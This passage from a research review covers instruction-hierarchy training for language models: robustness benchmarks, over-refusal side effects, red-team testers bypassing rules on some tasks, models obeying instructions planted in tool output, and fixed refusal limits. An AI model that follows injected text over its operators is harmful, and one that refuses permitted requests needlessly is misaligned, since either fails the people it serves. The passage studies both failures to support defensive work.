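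Teaching the ranking can also make a model refuse too much. Some of Chen and colleagues' models scored above 100%, meaning they did better with a conflict than without one. The researchers conclude that training also needs examples without conflicts. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) takes this approach with reinforcement learning. Half of the user prompts conflict with the system prompt, and the model must still help with the parts that don't conflict.

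When Guo and colleagues left out the tasks that penalised needless refusals, average robustness rose slightly, from 94.1% to 95.7%, but the helpfulness score in their safety tests fell from 0.77 to 0.61.

### How well the ranking holds

*Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) summarises earlier results in which stating the ranking of instructions in the prompt often had little effect on models without special training. Models also responded more to social signs of authority than to the intended ranking.

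Training on IH-Challenge raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness across 16 benchmarks from 84.1% to 94.1%. In conversations where users contradicted developers, the score rose from 0.83 to 0.95, but when developers contradicted the system message, it stayed at 0.86. The second conflict matters for alignment instructions because how the model handles it determines whether an operator can loosen a limit set by the provider. The training also reduced the model's win rate against an older OpenAI model in ordinary chat from 71% to 66%.

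Fixed tests can overstate how well a ranking withstands a determined attacker. Paid testers who could keep revising their attempts got around the rules on 36.2% of tasks with the original model, 11.7% with the trained model, and 7.1% when the trained model also checked its own answers. Chen and colleagues didn't test their DPO-trained models this way, so those models' gains may be less durable than the benchmark scores suggest.

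McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026), in *IH-Benchmark*, tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions. Overall compliance varied widely, from 32.9% to 97.8%. On average, models followed the system over the user in 84.6% of cases, but followed the user over text returned by a tool in only 69.6%. Models that did well on the first test didn't always do well on the second, so an assistant that follows its alignment instruction when a user contradicts it may still obey a contrary instruction in a web page.

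McCauley and colleagues also tried stricter wording in the system message, including explicit warnings about untrusted text. This helped some models, and the effect also depended on how the conflicting instruction arrived.

### Limits that no instruction can lift

A second reply is to rule out some behaviour regardless of instructions. In the procedure for ranking instructions, this means starting with a smaller set B that already excludes, for example, help with building a bomb. Later steps can only shrink the set, so no role can restore an excluded behaviour.

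In preference training, the equivalent is a pair with the same winner under every instruction. Such pairs push the model towards refusal in general, and this effect will tend to carry over to a new instruction that produces a similar gradient. This kind of spread damaged the uncensored setting in Gallego's DPO runs, but it is useful for enforcing a fixed limit.

The spread can also affect requests that the model should answer, such as the one about the lock, so the data still need flipped pairs for those. In Wanaskar and colleagues' ten sample answers about intimidating a neighbour, the model refuses in every mode, as intended. They also propose a conditional safety score that falls when the permissive mode produces harmful answers.

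Training can make a model unlikely to breach a fixed limit, but it can't guarantee that the model never will. A model that refuses a forbidden request with probability 0.999 will still comply about once in a thousand attempts. A separate check on the output can catch some of these failures, as it did for Guo and colleagues' testers.

### Restricting who can write the instruction

Operators can also control access to the alignment instruction by keeping it on their own servers or letting users choose only from a short list of approved texts. With a fixed list, the model never has to interpret unfamiliar wording, and developers can test every option in advance. However, a fixed list gives up the flexibility that Janus was designed to provide.

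Restricting who can write the instructions doesn't ensure that the model follows them. Krishnan and colleagues warn that people may treat readable rules as guarantees even when the model follows them unreliably. They also argue that limits written in a prompt are easier to override than limits trained into the weights, although they didn't test this.

Access control works only while the operator runs the model. Gallego publicly released the models trained with configurable safety tuning, and anyone who downloads one can write its system prompt.
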